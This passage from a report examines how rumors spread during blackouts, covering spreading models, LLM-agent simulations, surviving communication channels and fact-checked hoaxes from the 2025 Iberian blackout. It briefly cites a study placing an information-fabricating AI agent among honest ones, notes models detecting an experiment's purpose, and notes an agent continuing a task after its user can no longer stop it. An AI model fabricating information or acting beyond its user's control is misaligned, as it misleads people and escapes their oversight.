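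Retelling makes a rumor less accurate when people misremember it, but can make it more accurate when they are able to check it. During an outage, people can check a neighbor's claim that the water has failed on the next street by walking over and turning on a tap, but they can't inspect a power company's control room. Discussion should therefore improve local claims about what to do more often than claims about the cause, though nobody seems to have tested this in a blackout. Checking also takes time, and people who hear that a dam is about to burst may not want to spend an hour comparing sources.

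### What copying a file changes

People can forward a picture, a recording or a forged notice by phone without having to remember it. The tenth person receives the same logo, wording and date as the first. Even the kinds of numbers that soldiers garbled arrive intact, so the file itself loses little detail through leveling.

People can change the context of the pictures and messages they share. They can put a new caption on an old photograph, as somebody did with the escalator picture during the Iberian blackout. They can also forward a notice without the doubts they would have expressed in conversation. A true message can become false as it ages. "Power will return at six tonight" is misleading if people are still forwarding it the next day.

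Exact copying preserves errors as well as facts. When the soldiers Caplow studied retold a rumor, they could drop a detail that had proved wrong, but a copied forged notice keeps its false details however many people have objected to them. Critics can add corrections alongside it, with mixed results. When skeptics in the online newsgroups Donovan studied asked why no newspaper had reported an alleged kidnapping, believers answered that somebody had paid to keep it quiet, so the objections helped make the rumor harder to disprove.

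AI tools could bring back some of the old distortions. A program that summarizes a long official notice may drop an important exception, and a program that rewrites a rumor for 20 towns can fit each version to local expectations before anyone has passed it on. In the affected area, people whose phones fail would also have to rely on memory and speech again. A man who saw a refinery video before his battery died can only describe it, and his neighbors can't watch it to check whether it showed a fire or just black smoke.

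### A simple model of spreading

Mathematicians have worked out how far a rumor would spread if people followed a few simple rules. Daley and Kendall proposed the classic model in the 1960s, and *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks* (2026) still uses its three groups: ignorants, who have not heard the rumor; spreaders, who are passing it on; and stiflers, who have stopped passing it on. An ignorant who meets a spreader may become a spreader, while a spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumor may decide it is stale and become a stifler.

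Let x be the share of people who are ignorant and y the share who are spreaders. Each spreader contacts k people an hour. The chance that a contact turns an ignorant into a spreader is λ, and the chance that a contact with somebody who already knows makes the spreader stop is α. In the version by Maki and Thompson, where only the person who started the conversation may stop, the shares change like this:

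dx/dt = −kλxy

dy/dt = kλxy − kαy(1 − x)

The term 1 − x is the share of people who already know, whether or not they are still talking. Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

dy/dx = −1 + (α/λ)(1 − x)/x

At the start almost everyone is ignorant, so x is 1 and y is practically 0. Integrating from there gives

y = (1 + α/λ)(1 − x) + (α/λ) ln x

The rumor is over when nobody is spreading it. Setting y to 0 and rearranging gives the share of people it never reaches:

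ln x = −(1 + λ/α)(1 − x)

One solution is x = 1, which means the rumor never started. The other depends only on the ratio of λ to α.

| λ/α | Never hear the rumor | Largest share spreading it at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 19% |
| 1 | 20% | 31% |
| 2 | 6% | 45% |

The middle row shows the classic case. Lebensztayn and Rodriguez (2025), in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*, proved that the peak proportion of spreaders approaches about 30.7 percent in a very large population, even when people meet at random. About a fifth of people never hear the rumor because, toward the end, spreaders mostly meet people who already know it and stop passing it on.

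The table also suggests how much further a rumor could spread with a more convincing fake. If a realistic AI-made video doubles the chance that a viewer passes the claim on, a weak rumor that would have reached 58 percent of people reaches 80 percent, but one that would have reached 80 percent reaches only 94. Realistic video adds most to claims that people would otherwise have ignored, while an alarming claim about the water supply may spread widely without it.

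### Fewer contacts and longer outages

The number of contacts, k, appears in both original equations but drops out of the final result. Halving k halves the speed of the whole process but doesn't change how many people the rumor eventually reaches. In the next table, one person in a thousand is spreading the rumor at the start, and every contact is assumed to have an effect (λ = α = 1).

| Contacts per hour | Time until half have heard | Heard after 8 hours | Heard in the end |
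|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 hours | 79% | 80% |
| 1 | 7.5 hours | 57% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 15 hours | 5% | 80% |

A failing phone network slows a rumor by reducing contact between people. If the power returns after eight hours, the rumor has reached one person in twenty instead of most of the city, and the return of power may make it irrelevant. If the outage lasts three days, the rumor reaches about as many people as it would have with working phones. Measurements from short blackouts could therefore overstate how well a failing phone network protects against rumor in long ones.

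An important exception is the model in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks* (Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues, 2008), in which spreaders also stop on their own because they forget or lose interest. The rate of contact then affects how many people eventually hear the rumor, and if the rate is too low, the rumor dies out. Suppose the average spreader would lose interest after an hour even without meeting anyone who already knew. The rumor reaches 64 percent of people with four contacts an hour and 45 percent with two, but with one it dies out.

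Which version fits better probably depends on the claim. People may tire of a theory about satellites by evening, but a parent who has heard that the water is about to fail has reason to keep telling people until it fails or the danger passes. When people are in contact less often, trivial rumors should therefore be more likely to die out than urgent ones.

Real people also don't mix evenly. When Nekovee and colleagues ran the version in which spreaders stop only by losing interest, a rumor took nearly twice as long to reach half of a random network as half of a network with a few very well-connected members. When spreaders stopped only after meeting people who already knew the rumor, the well-connected members still made it spread faster at first, but it reached fewer people in the end because these members blocked its path to others once they stopped passing it on. In a blackout, a shopkeeper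 or the caretaker of a large building might have the same effect, spreading the news quickly at first and later dismissing it as old.

### News from outside

So far the rumor has traveled only by word of mouth from one starting point. Now add an outside feed, such as a radio station or relatives telephoning from another region, which reaches 5 percent of the remaining ignorants every hour. With the feed alone,

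dx/dt = −0.05x, so x = e^(−0.05t)

After ten hours, x is about 0.61, so about 39 percent of people have heard. In the slow case above, with one contact every two hours, word of mouth alone would have reached only about 12 percent by then.

Together they reach more than 80 percent, if everyone who hears the claim from outside also starts passing it on. This is far more than the two figures added together. A rumor with one starting point spends hours growing from almost nothing, whereas the feed starts conversations all over the city at once. So even a weak outside source can matter a great deal when local talk is slow. (Which sources keep working in a blackout is a question about the channels themselves.)

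The model's arithmetic is the same for a fabricated news bulletin and an official announcement. It also leaves out much of what the experiments found. In the model, the claim never changes, no rival explanation appears, nobody checks the claim, and everyone who accepts it passes it on. The model is useful for comparing how fast claims spread and showing how a change in contacts could affect that spread, but its percentages are not forecasts for any actual blackout.

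### Simulations with language models

Some researchers have tried to add the missing psychology by replacing the equations with AI-generated characters. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) placed 100 to 168 of these characters in artificial social networks. Every character ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had a name, age, job and personality. In each of 500 steps, one character read the posts it could see, wrote a new one for its friends, and marked each of four rumors as true or false.

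Depending on the setup, a rumor spread to anywhere from none to 83 percent of the characters. Among the networks compared, the most susceptible had few connections per character, and up to half of its members accepted a rumor. Rumors spread less in a denser network copied from real Facebook friendships. All four rumors spread widely when they began with the best-connected characters and those characters also posted most often.

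The range from nothing to 83 percent reflects the choice of settings more than how people behave. The prompt specified how readily each character should accept rumors, in one case "even if there are doubts or criticisms", and characters with more credulous instructions accepted more. The prompt also called the claims rumors. The model could use its training to reject some of them, such as the claims that a dinosaur was living in Yellowstone and that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu had survived, but it would have no such knowledge about a substation that failed ten minutes ago.

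*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audits 576 simulations that use language models to study social behavior. More than nine in ten failed at least one of six basic requirements, such as giving characters different backgrounds, letting them interact, and not instructing them to behave in the way the study claims to discover. Current models identified an experiment's purpose from its instructions 65 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for older models in an earlier check, so more capable models may make worse test subjects.

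The audit also repeated some of the experiments. One study of fake news had told its characters that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same. With that instruction, 56 percent of the characters ended up believing the fake story. The figure fell to 33 percent when the auditors removed it.

In a test where a language model retold a message through a chain of 15 characters, the original prompt asked for accuracy. Without that request, the meaning drifted faster, and the auditors found no statistically significant difference from a chain told to be as inaccurate as possible. This looks like Allport and Postman's result with people, but a language model doesn't forget a picture the way a person does. Similar drift can have different causes, so a remedy that works for people might not work for models, or the reverse.

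Comparisons with real behavior are more informative. In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated three real Reddit discussions. The simulated users' opinions varied less than those of the real users, and the match between their stances scored 0.63, where 1 would be perfect. Changing how the simulated users processed social information raised the score to 0.75. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) compared simulations with real chains of posts on the social network Bluesky. Each of its four main findings held for only three of the six chains.

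The closest test to an infrastructure outage involves a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) compared simulated daily routines with a household survey. Characters without real behavioral data showed only 21 percent of the change in activity that the survey found, while those with such data showed 46 percent. A blackout would probably be harder to simulate because there are fewer surveys to draw on and people's options change by the hour.

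For now these simulations can't show how many people in a city without power would believe a claim or act on it. Researchers can use them to test whether a result depends on the wording of a prompt, or to find possibilities to look for in real data. Some uses don't require lifelike characters. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Spread*, generate imaginary reactions to a news item to help a program decide whether it is fake. They can judge the method by whether it improves detection, which it did on their test data. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) places one AI agent that fabricates information among five honest ones, then removes that agent to test whether false beliefs persist. This study is about groups of AI agents themselves, which is relevant now that people use such agents.

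Planners have started to use simulations too. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency preparedness, describes a simulation in which people can spread a message or evacuate. One version puts a misinformation warning on every message they spread. Each message goes to a random 70 percent of the population. That may be reasonable when phones work, but in a blackout, the share of people a message can reach is one of the main things a planner would need to find out.

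## Which communication channels survive an outage

During the 2025 Iberian blackout, the share of people a message could reach fell for about nine hours, then recovered one region at a time. Mobile masts, phones and radio stations all had some reserve power, but it ran out at very different times.

### From the mains to the phone

A message reaches a phone only if every system along the way has power. The phone needs a charged battery, and the nearest mast needs electricity. The backhaul (the fiber or radio link that joins the mast to the rest of the network) and the operator's core (the central computers that connect calls and data) need electricity too. An app usually also needs a working data center.

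Home internet fails first. *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, by engineers at the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, explains why. Old copper telephone lines often carried enough current to run a simple handset, but fiber carries none, so a household's router goes dead without mains power even if the operator's equipment is still running.

Mobile phone masts in Portugal have backup batteries that last two to eight hours, and generators support the most critical masts. A fully charged phone lasts about 20 hours in moderate use, including seven with the screen on, so it will usually outlast the mast it depends on. A phone with a quarter of its charge left may run out first.

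### The Iberian blackout, hour by hour

Kehoe's *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse* (2025) estimates how many people had no service at all, using background signal scans from phones. The scans come from Ookla, the company behind the Speedtest app. Cloudflare's *How the April 28, 2025, power outage in Portugal and Spain impacted Internet traffic* (2025) provides the internet traffic figures. Cloudflare delivers and protects websites, so it can see how much traffic a country's networks are sending.

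| Time in Spain | Mobile service, from Kehoe | Internet traffic against a week earlier, from Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12:33 | Under 0.5% of users without service | Normal |
| 12:33 to 13:00 | Masts with little or no backup fail | Down about 60% at once |
| 14:30 | About 12% without service on the worst-affected network | Still falling |
| 17:30 | Larger batteries running out | Down about 80% |
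| 21:00 to 22:00 | More than half without service in many regions | |
| 06:00 next day | More than half still without service in parts of Andalusia | |

Mast failures slowed for several hours in the afternoon, probably because operators had fitted their masts with batteries of a few standard sizes. When the larger batteries ran out, many masts failed at around the same time.

*From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025) reports that more than one in three mobile users in Portugal had no service at the peak. The share varied widely by operator. At each operator's worst point, just over 16 percent of MEO's subscribers had no service, compared with nearly 30 percent of NOS's, almost 70 percent of Vodafone's and more than 90 percent of DIGI's. DIGI's subscribers had trouble connecting for more than a day, which suggests that its core network failed as well as its masts.

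These differences affect how news travels between neighbors. Suppose 60 percent of people in a district have no signal, as in the worst-hit parts of Portugal, and the losses are random. The chance that all ten adults in a small apartment block have no signal is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Real losses are less random, since a failed mast affects everyone nearby on that network, but neighbors often use different operators. One resident with a signal could pass claims from outside, true or false, to the whole block. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

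Operators fell back on 2G and 4G, which use less power and let each mast cover a wider area. INESC TEC reports that this preserved coverage for voice and text messages but reduced capacity, so people whose phones showed a signal often couldn't make a call. Demand had also risen, and mobile voice traffic at the Spanish operator Telefónica was 50 percent above normal, according to Converge Digest. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that people could still reach the emergency number, 112, wherever at least one mobile network was working, but that access from fixed lines was severely restricted (Lusa, *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts*, 2025).

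Some other evidence suggests that older mobile technology holds up well. *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025) studied one operator's masts in the 2024 floods in southern Brazil and found that 2G had the lowest failure rate, at 22 percent. But only about one mast in twenty used 2G, and water damages equipment in ways that a power cut does not, so the result may partly reflect where those masts stood.

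The internet beyond people's homes kept running. Hohlfeld, in *When the Lights Went Out*, studied four exchange points, where networks pass data to one another. Traffic fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes, then settled at typical nighttime levels. Hours later, backup generators began to fail at one large data center, which disrupted global internet routing more than the blackout itself had. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how Europe's internet depends on its power grid, also mentions disruption outside the blackout area, in Morocco and Angola, whose networks connect to the rest of the world partly through Spain and Portugal.

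Spain plans to require operators to maintain four hours of backup mobile coverage for half the population in the first year and 75 percent in the third, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). In late October the rule still needed cabinet approval, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026). In the April 2025 outage, four hours of backup would have lasted until about 16:30, well before losses peaked, but it would have covered the time when people were first trying to find out what had happened.

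### Why radio lasts longer

A radio transmitter covers a much larger area than a mobile mast, so a broadcaster has fewer sites to keep running. INESC TEC counts about 40 transmitters for Antena 1, Portugal's main public station, against as many as 5,000 masts for a single mobile operator. Putting generators at the main transmitters is practical, but equipping every mast would be very expensive. A small FM receiver can run for up to 50 hours on two batteries because it doesn't transmit. Extra listeners add no load to a transmitter, so a surge in demand can't jam a broadcast the way it can jam a phone network.

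Radio stations still need to prepare for outages. *Radio Pierces the Great Blackout* (Sitts, 1965) describes how New York's stations coped when the power failed in November 1965. All the affected stations went off the air, and most of those that returned did so within an hour. WCBS had diesel generators that started automatically. WABC took 15 minutes to return, partly because the line from its studio to its transmitter was dead and engineers had to use an ordinary business telephone line. WOR's generator was about to run out of fuel around midnight when a businessman who had heard about the problem on the air drove in from New Jersey and carried seven gallons up 24 flights of stairs. WQXR had no emergency power and stayed silent all night. Several stations were helped by having transmitters in parts of New Jersey that still had electricity, but this would not help in a larger blackout.

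Many New Yorkers could listen to the radio during the 1965 blackout because they owned battery-powered transistor sets. Smithsonian magazine's *When New York City Lost Power in 1965, Radio Saved the Day* reports that the television networks were improvising and that only one of the city's six major daily newspapers came out the next morning. Nobody yet knew what had caused the blackout, but the government could use radio to tell people that the country was not under attack.

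In 2025 Antena 1 began a special broadcast at noon, less than half an hour after Portugal lost power. All the public stations joined it at four o'clock. Conselho de Opinião da RTP's *Voto de louvor à rádio pública* (2025), a tribute from the public broadcaster's own advisory council, credits the broadcaster's separate transmitter network for the coverage. The council had reason to favor the broadcaster, but INESC TEC also found no apparent failures in the FM system. Most stations without national coverage, however, couldn't broadcast because they had no generators, according to Portugal Resident's *The day radio won*.

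About 62 percent of adults surveyed in Spain listened to the radio for news during the blackout of April 28, 2025. The figure comes from *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), for which CIS, the state polling institute, telephoned 1,752 adults in the two days after the blackout. Half of the respondents already owned a battery radio and another 3 percent bought or borrowed one that day, so some listeners presumably used a car radio or a neighbor's set. The survey may have missed people whose phones were still not working.

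Only 42 percent of listeners tuned in within an hour, so about a quarter of all adults had heard radio news by then. Until then, everyone else had to rely on their phones, other people or guesswork. Phones could help more if they received FM radio, as many older models could. Manufacturers have largely dropped the feature, partly because it used the headphone cable as an antenna and new phones often have no headphone socket.

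### Phone alerts and satellites

Portugal's civil protection authority tried to warn people by text message between 6 p.m. and midnight. Portugal Resident reports that the message reached only 2.5 million customers because the operators had technical problems. Text messages also go to one number at a time, so sending millions takes a while even when the network is working normally.

Cell broadcast avoids that queue. A mast sends one alert to every phone in range, and the phone needs no app or internet connection. But the mast must have power and a working link to the network, and an official has to approve the alert while enough masts are still running. Judging by Kehoe's figures, an alert at 1 p.m. could have reached most people in Spain whose phones were on. By 9 p.m., it would have missed more than half of users in many regions. If an authority waits until it knows the cause before sending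 an alert, the alert may not reach many of the people it is meant for.

Satellites can bypass the masts. *Lunes Sin Luz* (Madory, 2025) tracked Starlink, whose customers connect through a dish at home. Traffic through its Madrid hub stopped in the early evening, but the company moved Spanish customers to hubs in London and Milan, and those who could power their dishes stayed online. Satellite-to-phone service works without a dish, but it requires a compatible phone with some charge, an operator that offers the service, a fairly clear view of the sky and a ground station with power. Users across a wide area share a small capacity, so it suits text messages much better than video.

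### When only an online service fails

On 5 December 2025, a configuration change at Cloudflare disrupted web traffic for about 25 minutes. The company had made the change to protect customers from a newly found software vulnerability. Electricity and phone signal didn't depend on the affected service, so people who couldn't open one website could try another, turn on the television or ask about the outage on a social network that was still working.

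On 20 May 2025 Spanish phone networks failed in the early hours, and the emergency number stopped working in several areas, according to IEEE ComSoc's *España hit with major telecom blackout after power outage April 28th*. Telefónica blamed planned maintenance. Emergency services in Valencia, Aragón and the Basque Country posted alternative numbers on social media, PhoneArena reports. These posts helped people who still had some connection, but anyone could have published a similar post with a false number.

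If a banking system fails, customers have an urgent problem and nearly every communication channel still works. A fabricated video of the bank's chief executive telling people to move their savings could reach a customer standing at a dead cash machine. The bank's denial could reach that customer just as easily, and the customer could also phone a relative or check several news sites. In a long blackout, many of the people with the most reason to worry would never receive such a video. Both synthetic media and corrections can therefore reach people more easily in an online failure than in a long blackout. This comparison is an inference from which channels work, since none of these measurements covers what people watched.

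### Video outside, words inside

Some people in the affected area could still watch video at first. Cloudflare saw traffic on part of MEO's mobile network more than double after the power went out, then fall to about half its usual level. Median download speeds in Portugal dropped from around 40 megabits per second to as low as 15, which is still enough to watch a clip, but the median excludes people who had no working connection.

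By evening, people outside the affected area could probably receive video much more easily than people inside it. A single text message holds at most 140 bytes, and a short four-megabyte video is nearly 30,000 times larger. Operators were also prioritizing voice and text. Claims inside the affected area would therefore increasingly have spread through text messages, phone calls and face-to-face conversations.

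A fake video can still influence people who never see it. A woman in Paris might watch one and call her father in Seville, or a radio presenter with a generator and an internet connection might describe it on the air. The father hears only the claim, so the video's realism matters mainly because it convinced his daughter. Radio is the greater risk because it reaches many people at once. In 1965, stations in Burlington and Rochester broadcast false or unchecked reports.

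### When service returns

Mobile service came back with the electricity. In Spain it improved early in the Basque Country, Catalonia and Castile and León, but not until the next morning in parts of Andalusia. Kehoe reports that Movistar, Telefónica's mobile network, took almost a day and a half to get the share of users without service below 2 percent. On 29 April the prime minister said that mobile phones and fiber were working in 90 percent of the country, according to a transcript from La Moncloa (2025), his official residence.

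Phone networks and messaging apps store many undelivered messages and send them when the phone reconnects. A woman in Málaga might receive a two o'clock warning about the water supply, a five o'clock denial and a dozen videos from cousins abroad, all within a minute. If her sister sent the warning but the denial was only on the city's website, she may see only the warning. Much of the synthetic media that onlookers shared during the day would also reach the affected area when phones reconnect.

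Someone who receives a rumor after service returns can check it more easily because she has light, television and a search engine. Many of the instructions in these rumors will also be out of date. The more dangerous ones would be those that still seem to apply, such as a warning that the power will fail again at midnight.

### Chatbots in the cloud and models on the phone

Most chatbots run in data centers, which may be in another country. In a regional blackout, such a chatbot can keep answering people elsewhere while people in the affected area cannot reach it. A typed question and its answer use little data, so a chatbot may stay usable for some time after video stops loading. At the evening peak, more than half of mobile users in many parts of Spain would have been unable to connect to one. These are inferences from the network measurements, which do not count chatbot use. An AI agent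 could also continue a task in the data center after its user has lost the connection and can no longer stop it.

Small language models that run on the phone itself need no network. They could translate a radio bulletin for a tourist who types in what she hears, or explain how to keep food safe in a warm refrigerator. But without a connection, a model has no information about events after its training except what the user types in. It can't reliably explain why the power failed or predict when the power will return, although it may still produce a confident answer. Running the model also drains the phone's battery, which the user may need to call 112.

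## Rumors in the Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:56 Spanish time, 23 minutes after the power failed, a Portuguese text presented as a CNN report appeared on Facebook. Maldita.es' *Disinformation about the blackout went around the world* identifies it as the first false claim that the organization's fact-checkers detected that day. The text claimed that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called the outage an attack on European sovereignty at a press conference, and that officials suspected groups backed by the Russian state. She had held no such press conference, and CNN had not published the report.

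### The invented CNN report

Maldita.es's *No, Ursula von der Leyen no ha dicho que el apagón se...* (2025) reproduces an English version of the rumor, with claims of failures in more than 15 countries, trouble at airports in Frankfurt, Paris and Madrid, and six Russian naval vessels near undersea cables. A reader in Lisbon could see that her own power was off, which made the rest more believable, but she had no quick way to check the claim about Frankfurt.

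The text spread on WhatsApp and appeared in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Indonesian. MediaLab, a research group at the Lisbon university Iscte, tried to trace it but could not establish who wrote it. According to Menos Fios' *Russian cyberattack is hypothesis behind blackout that affected Europe*, the researchers put the first posts at about 12:50 Spanish time and thought that the translations, including the Russian one, were based on a Portuguese version.

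Politicians helped spread the story. *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* (Jones, 2025) reports that Alvise Pérez, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, posted the false quotation on Telegram and cited CNN as the source. In Portugal, the minister Manuel Castro Almeida said on television that a cyberattack was possible. His colleague António Leitão Amaro had said only that the problem came from outside the country and that the government had set up a working group. MediaLab counted 25 news items about Castro Almeida's remarks and 18 about Leitão Amaro's, according to Portugal Resident's *Report compounds criticism of government's 'communication' during blackout*. On Facebook, news about a possible cyberattack drew three times as many interactions as the more cautious news.

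Spanish radio carried the Commission's denial by 14:30, about an hour and a half after the first post, and the news director of CNN Portugal called the story totally false, but it kept circulating. The next day the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled out a cyberattack, but Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez refused to exclude any explanation, and Spain's high court was investigating possible sabotage. Each position was reasonable given the available evidence, but together they gave people who believed the rumor official statements to quote.

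The clearest recorded harm is modest. In March 2026 the head of Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre told parliament that the fake report had caused "significant confusion" and a flood of enquiries to the center, according to Lusa's *CNCS finds no evidence of cyberattack* (2026). Staff had to deal with questions about the attack described in the fake report while they were trying to find out whether any attack had happened.

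Later posts used the hoax to make the people it had misquoted look like liars. ECO News' *Blackout, snap elections make country target for disinformation* describes posts claiming that von der Leyen and the Western media had wrongly accused Russia.

### The statement that Reuters withdrew

At 16:01 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published an explanation that it attributed to REN, Portugal's grid operator, although REN had issued no such statement. A "rare atmospheric phenomenon" had supposedly caused the blackout: extreme temperature differences in Spain had made the high-voltage lines oscillate, an effect called "induced atmospheric vibration". Sky News carried the explanation at 16:03, the BBC at 16:07 and CNN Portugal at 16:08. The Guardian also ran it, as did the Italian news agency Adnkronos in *Blackout, Portuguese operator, 'problem originated from a rare atmospheric phenomenon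 in Spain'* (2025).

CNN Portugal cited Reuters as its source. Maldita.es could not independently confirm that Reuters had sent the alert, but Reuters' *Alerts and story on Portugal operator REN withdrawn* (2025) confirms that it had. The agency withdrew several alerts and a story timed at 16:07 Spanish time, and said there would be no replacement. None of these accounts identifies who wrote the message.

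Parts of the message were close to the truth. The failure did begin in Spain, as Portuguese prime minister Luís Montenegro also said that day, and the grid had oscillated before it collapsed. But Spain's weather agency had recorded nothing unusual in the atmosphere.

The rumor that atmospheric vibration caused the blackout also included a claim that probably mattered more to people without power. The version that Rede Onda Digital published in Brazil said REN had warned that restoring the supply could take up to a week. A family that expects a week without power has good reason to buy water and fuel at once, whatever it believes about the cause. No study seems to have measured how many people in the affected area heard the warning or acted on it.

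REN disowned the statement on Tuesday, when most people had their power back. The Guardian and CNN Portugal corrected their articles, but Maldita.es found on 7 May that the BBC, Sky News, the Spanish radio network COPE and the Italian broadcaster Rai News had not. The Russian state agency TASS published a supposed fact-check that rejected claims of sabotage but, citing Sky News, gave the atmospheric phenomenon as the official cause.

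### False pictures and borrowed logos

Some of the satellite pictures showed the Iberian Peninsula in darkness, surrounded by brightly lit cities, while it was still daytime in Spain. One showed the Balearic Islands dark, though they had never lost power. According to the EBU's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the same picture also wrongly showed the Galician city of A Coruña without lights. The city had recovered about 35 percent of its supply by nightfall, at 21:32.

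Other pictures were real but old. A photograph said to show Sánchez and his ministers at a crisis meeting came from an ordinary cabinet meeting in January. A video said to show workers cheering as a nuclear plant was demolished showed the demolition of a coal plant in León in 2022. The false claim about the plant appeared in Spanish on the day of the blackout and then spread in Portuguese, English, French, Arabic and Korean, usually with complaints about green policies.

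On the evening of 29 April, Telegram channels posted a fake page from the British newspaper The Independent and a fake France 24 video, both blaming the blackout on European sanctions against Russia. Euronews (2025) reports that fact-checkers at the Spanish agency EFE, working with the activist group Antibot4Navalny, traced the claim to pro-Russian operations, including the Pravda network and Matryoshka, which impersonates news outlets and then asks journalists to verify the fakes. Maldita.es (2025) counted nearly 1,200 posts on Pravda's pages for Spain between 28 and 30 April, the most since they opened in late 2024. This count measures only output, and some of the Telegram channels the network promoted had fewer than 3,000 followers.

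### Blame for renewables

Talk of a cyberattack dominated the first day, and blame for wind and solar power grew 12 to 24 hours after the blackout began, according to the *Rapid Response Report* (2025) by Climate Action Against Disinformation. This coalition of campaign groups has a stake in how people see renewable energy. Its analysts found that English-language accounts and British newspapers blamed renewables first, and that posts in Spanish and Portuguese followed. The Daily Mail had raised the question within two hours, and the Daily Telegraph put net zero on its front page the next morning. On X, the news aggregator Visegrád 24 told its 1.5 million followers that the grid had collapsed after an "experiment" with renewable power.

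The argument reached the European Parliament in June, when a German member from the far-right AfD cited the blackout in a written question and urged support for nuclear power and gas, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation.

Unlike the CNN hoax, the claim that renewable energy caused the blackout had some factual basis. Solar plants were supplying about 60 percent of Spain's electricity at the time, and on 29 April Eduardo Prieto of Red Eléctrica said it was very possible that they had set off the disturbance. Philip Newell, a CAAD spokesman, suggested treating anyone who rushes to blame renewables before the facts are known as spreading disinformation, but an early guess can be honest. Some of the accounts that pushed the claim had a long record of attacking renewable energy, which is better evidence of intent to mislead than how quickly they posted.

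### What caused the blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts, who published their final report on 20 March 2026. They found that the voltage in Spain had risen too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

Grids keep voltage down partly by having generators and other equipment absorb reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. On 28 April, operators calmed two oscillations in the grid with measures that also raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) then gives the sequence by the second:

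- At 12:32:57, plants in Granada producing 355 megawatts disconnected.
- At 12:33:16, the grid lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second later 928 megawatts across five provinces.
- Plants that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected to protect themselves.
- By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

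The blackout was possible because conventional power stations did not control voltage effectively, many renewable plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to voltage, and operators switched some of the equipment that absorbs reactive power by hand, which was too slow. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). In its summary, Red Eléctrica (2026) stressed an oscillation that began at a plant in Badajoz and the wrongful disconnection of at least nine generators. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report in *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say* that the panel also criticized Red Eléctrica's monitoring, so the company had reason to emphasize other causes.

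The investigation therefore gives no support to the rumors that a cyberattack or strange weather caused the blackout. The way Spain allowed solar and wind plants to operate was one of several contributing factors, but it is misleading to say that solar power caused the blackout.

### How much of it needed AI

| Item | Type | Who passed it on |
|---|---|---|
| CNN report on a Russian attack | Plain text and impersonation | Alvise Pérez, WhatsApp users |
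| REN statement on the atmosphere | Plain text and impersonation | Reuters, BBC, Sky News, CGTN |
| Space station photograph with Spain darkened | Edited image | An Argentine news outlet |
| Picture from space with France dark too | Probably AI-generated | Social media users |
| Picture with the Balearic Islands dark | Edited or AI-generated, not established | Social media users |
| Escalator, cabinet meeting, falling power plant | Recycled footage | Social media users |
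| Refinery smoke in Biscay | Genuine footage, wrong explanation | Social media users |
| Independent page and France 24 video | Impersonation, AI use not established | Telegram channels, Pravda |
| Renewables to blame | Plain text, sometimes with charts | Newspapers, Visegrád 24, politicians |

Most of the known damage did not require AI. Only one item was probably AI-generated, and that judgment rests largely on two detection tools. The REN statement reached the BBC's readers as a few sentences of text. It was convincing because a respected news agency had vouched for it, and a realistic picture would have added little to its credibility.

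Some of the rumors may have been made with AI. A language model could have written and translated the report attributed to CNN in a minute, but so could a person with a translation program and some knowledge of news style. MediaLab found signs of machine translation or AI generation in some of the messages that blamed sanctions or energy policy. There is very little measurement of the damage the rumors did. Fact-checkers recorded who published the claims, but nobody recorded who left home, emptied a shop or ignored a genuine warning because of them.

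### Counting posts and comments

MediaLab studied social media posts made about the blackout between 28 April and 4 May. About 58 percent were on X and 34 percent on Facebook. The researchers classed 81 percent as neutral, 12 percent as believing or spreading the false accounts, and 6 percent as denying them. Posts from believers reached many more people than the fact-checks did.

The study found no widespread false belief, at least among public posts, but it could not measure private WhatsApp messages, through which the CNN text had spread. Cardoso, Moreno and colleagues (2025) later concluded in *Portuguese General Elections 2025* that the hoax had no significant effect on the campaign for the 18 May election. X's built-in chatbot also answered users' questions about the rumors during the week of the blackout, but the published summary doesn't indicate how accurate its answers were.

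Many people posted about the blackout from outside the affected area. CAAD found that only about 18 percent of Portuguese-language posts about it came from Portugal, and that Brazilians wrote many of the others. Of the 528,000 English posts CAAD found, about 140,000 contained terms such as "cyberattack" or "net zero". That count would include posts debunking the cyberattack claim, so it measures how many posts mentioned these subjects, not how many spread disinformation.

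*Analyzing Spanish-Language YouTube Discourse During the 2025 Iberian Peninsula Blackout* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label 76,398 comments on 360 videos uploaded on the day of the blackout. The model flagged 46.1 percent of the comments as containing misinformation. Only 4.6 percent of the flagged comments opposed the false claim.

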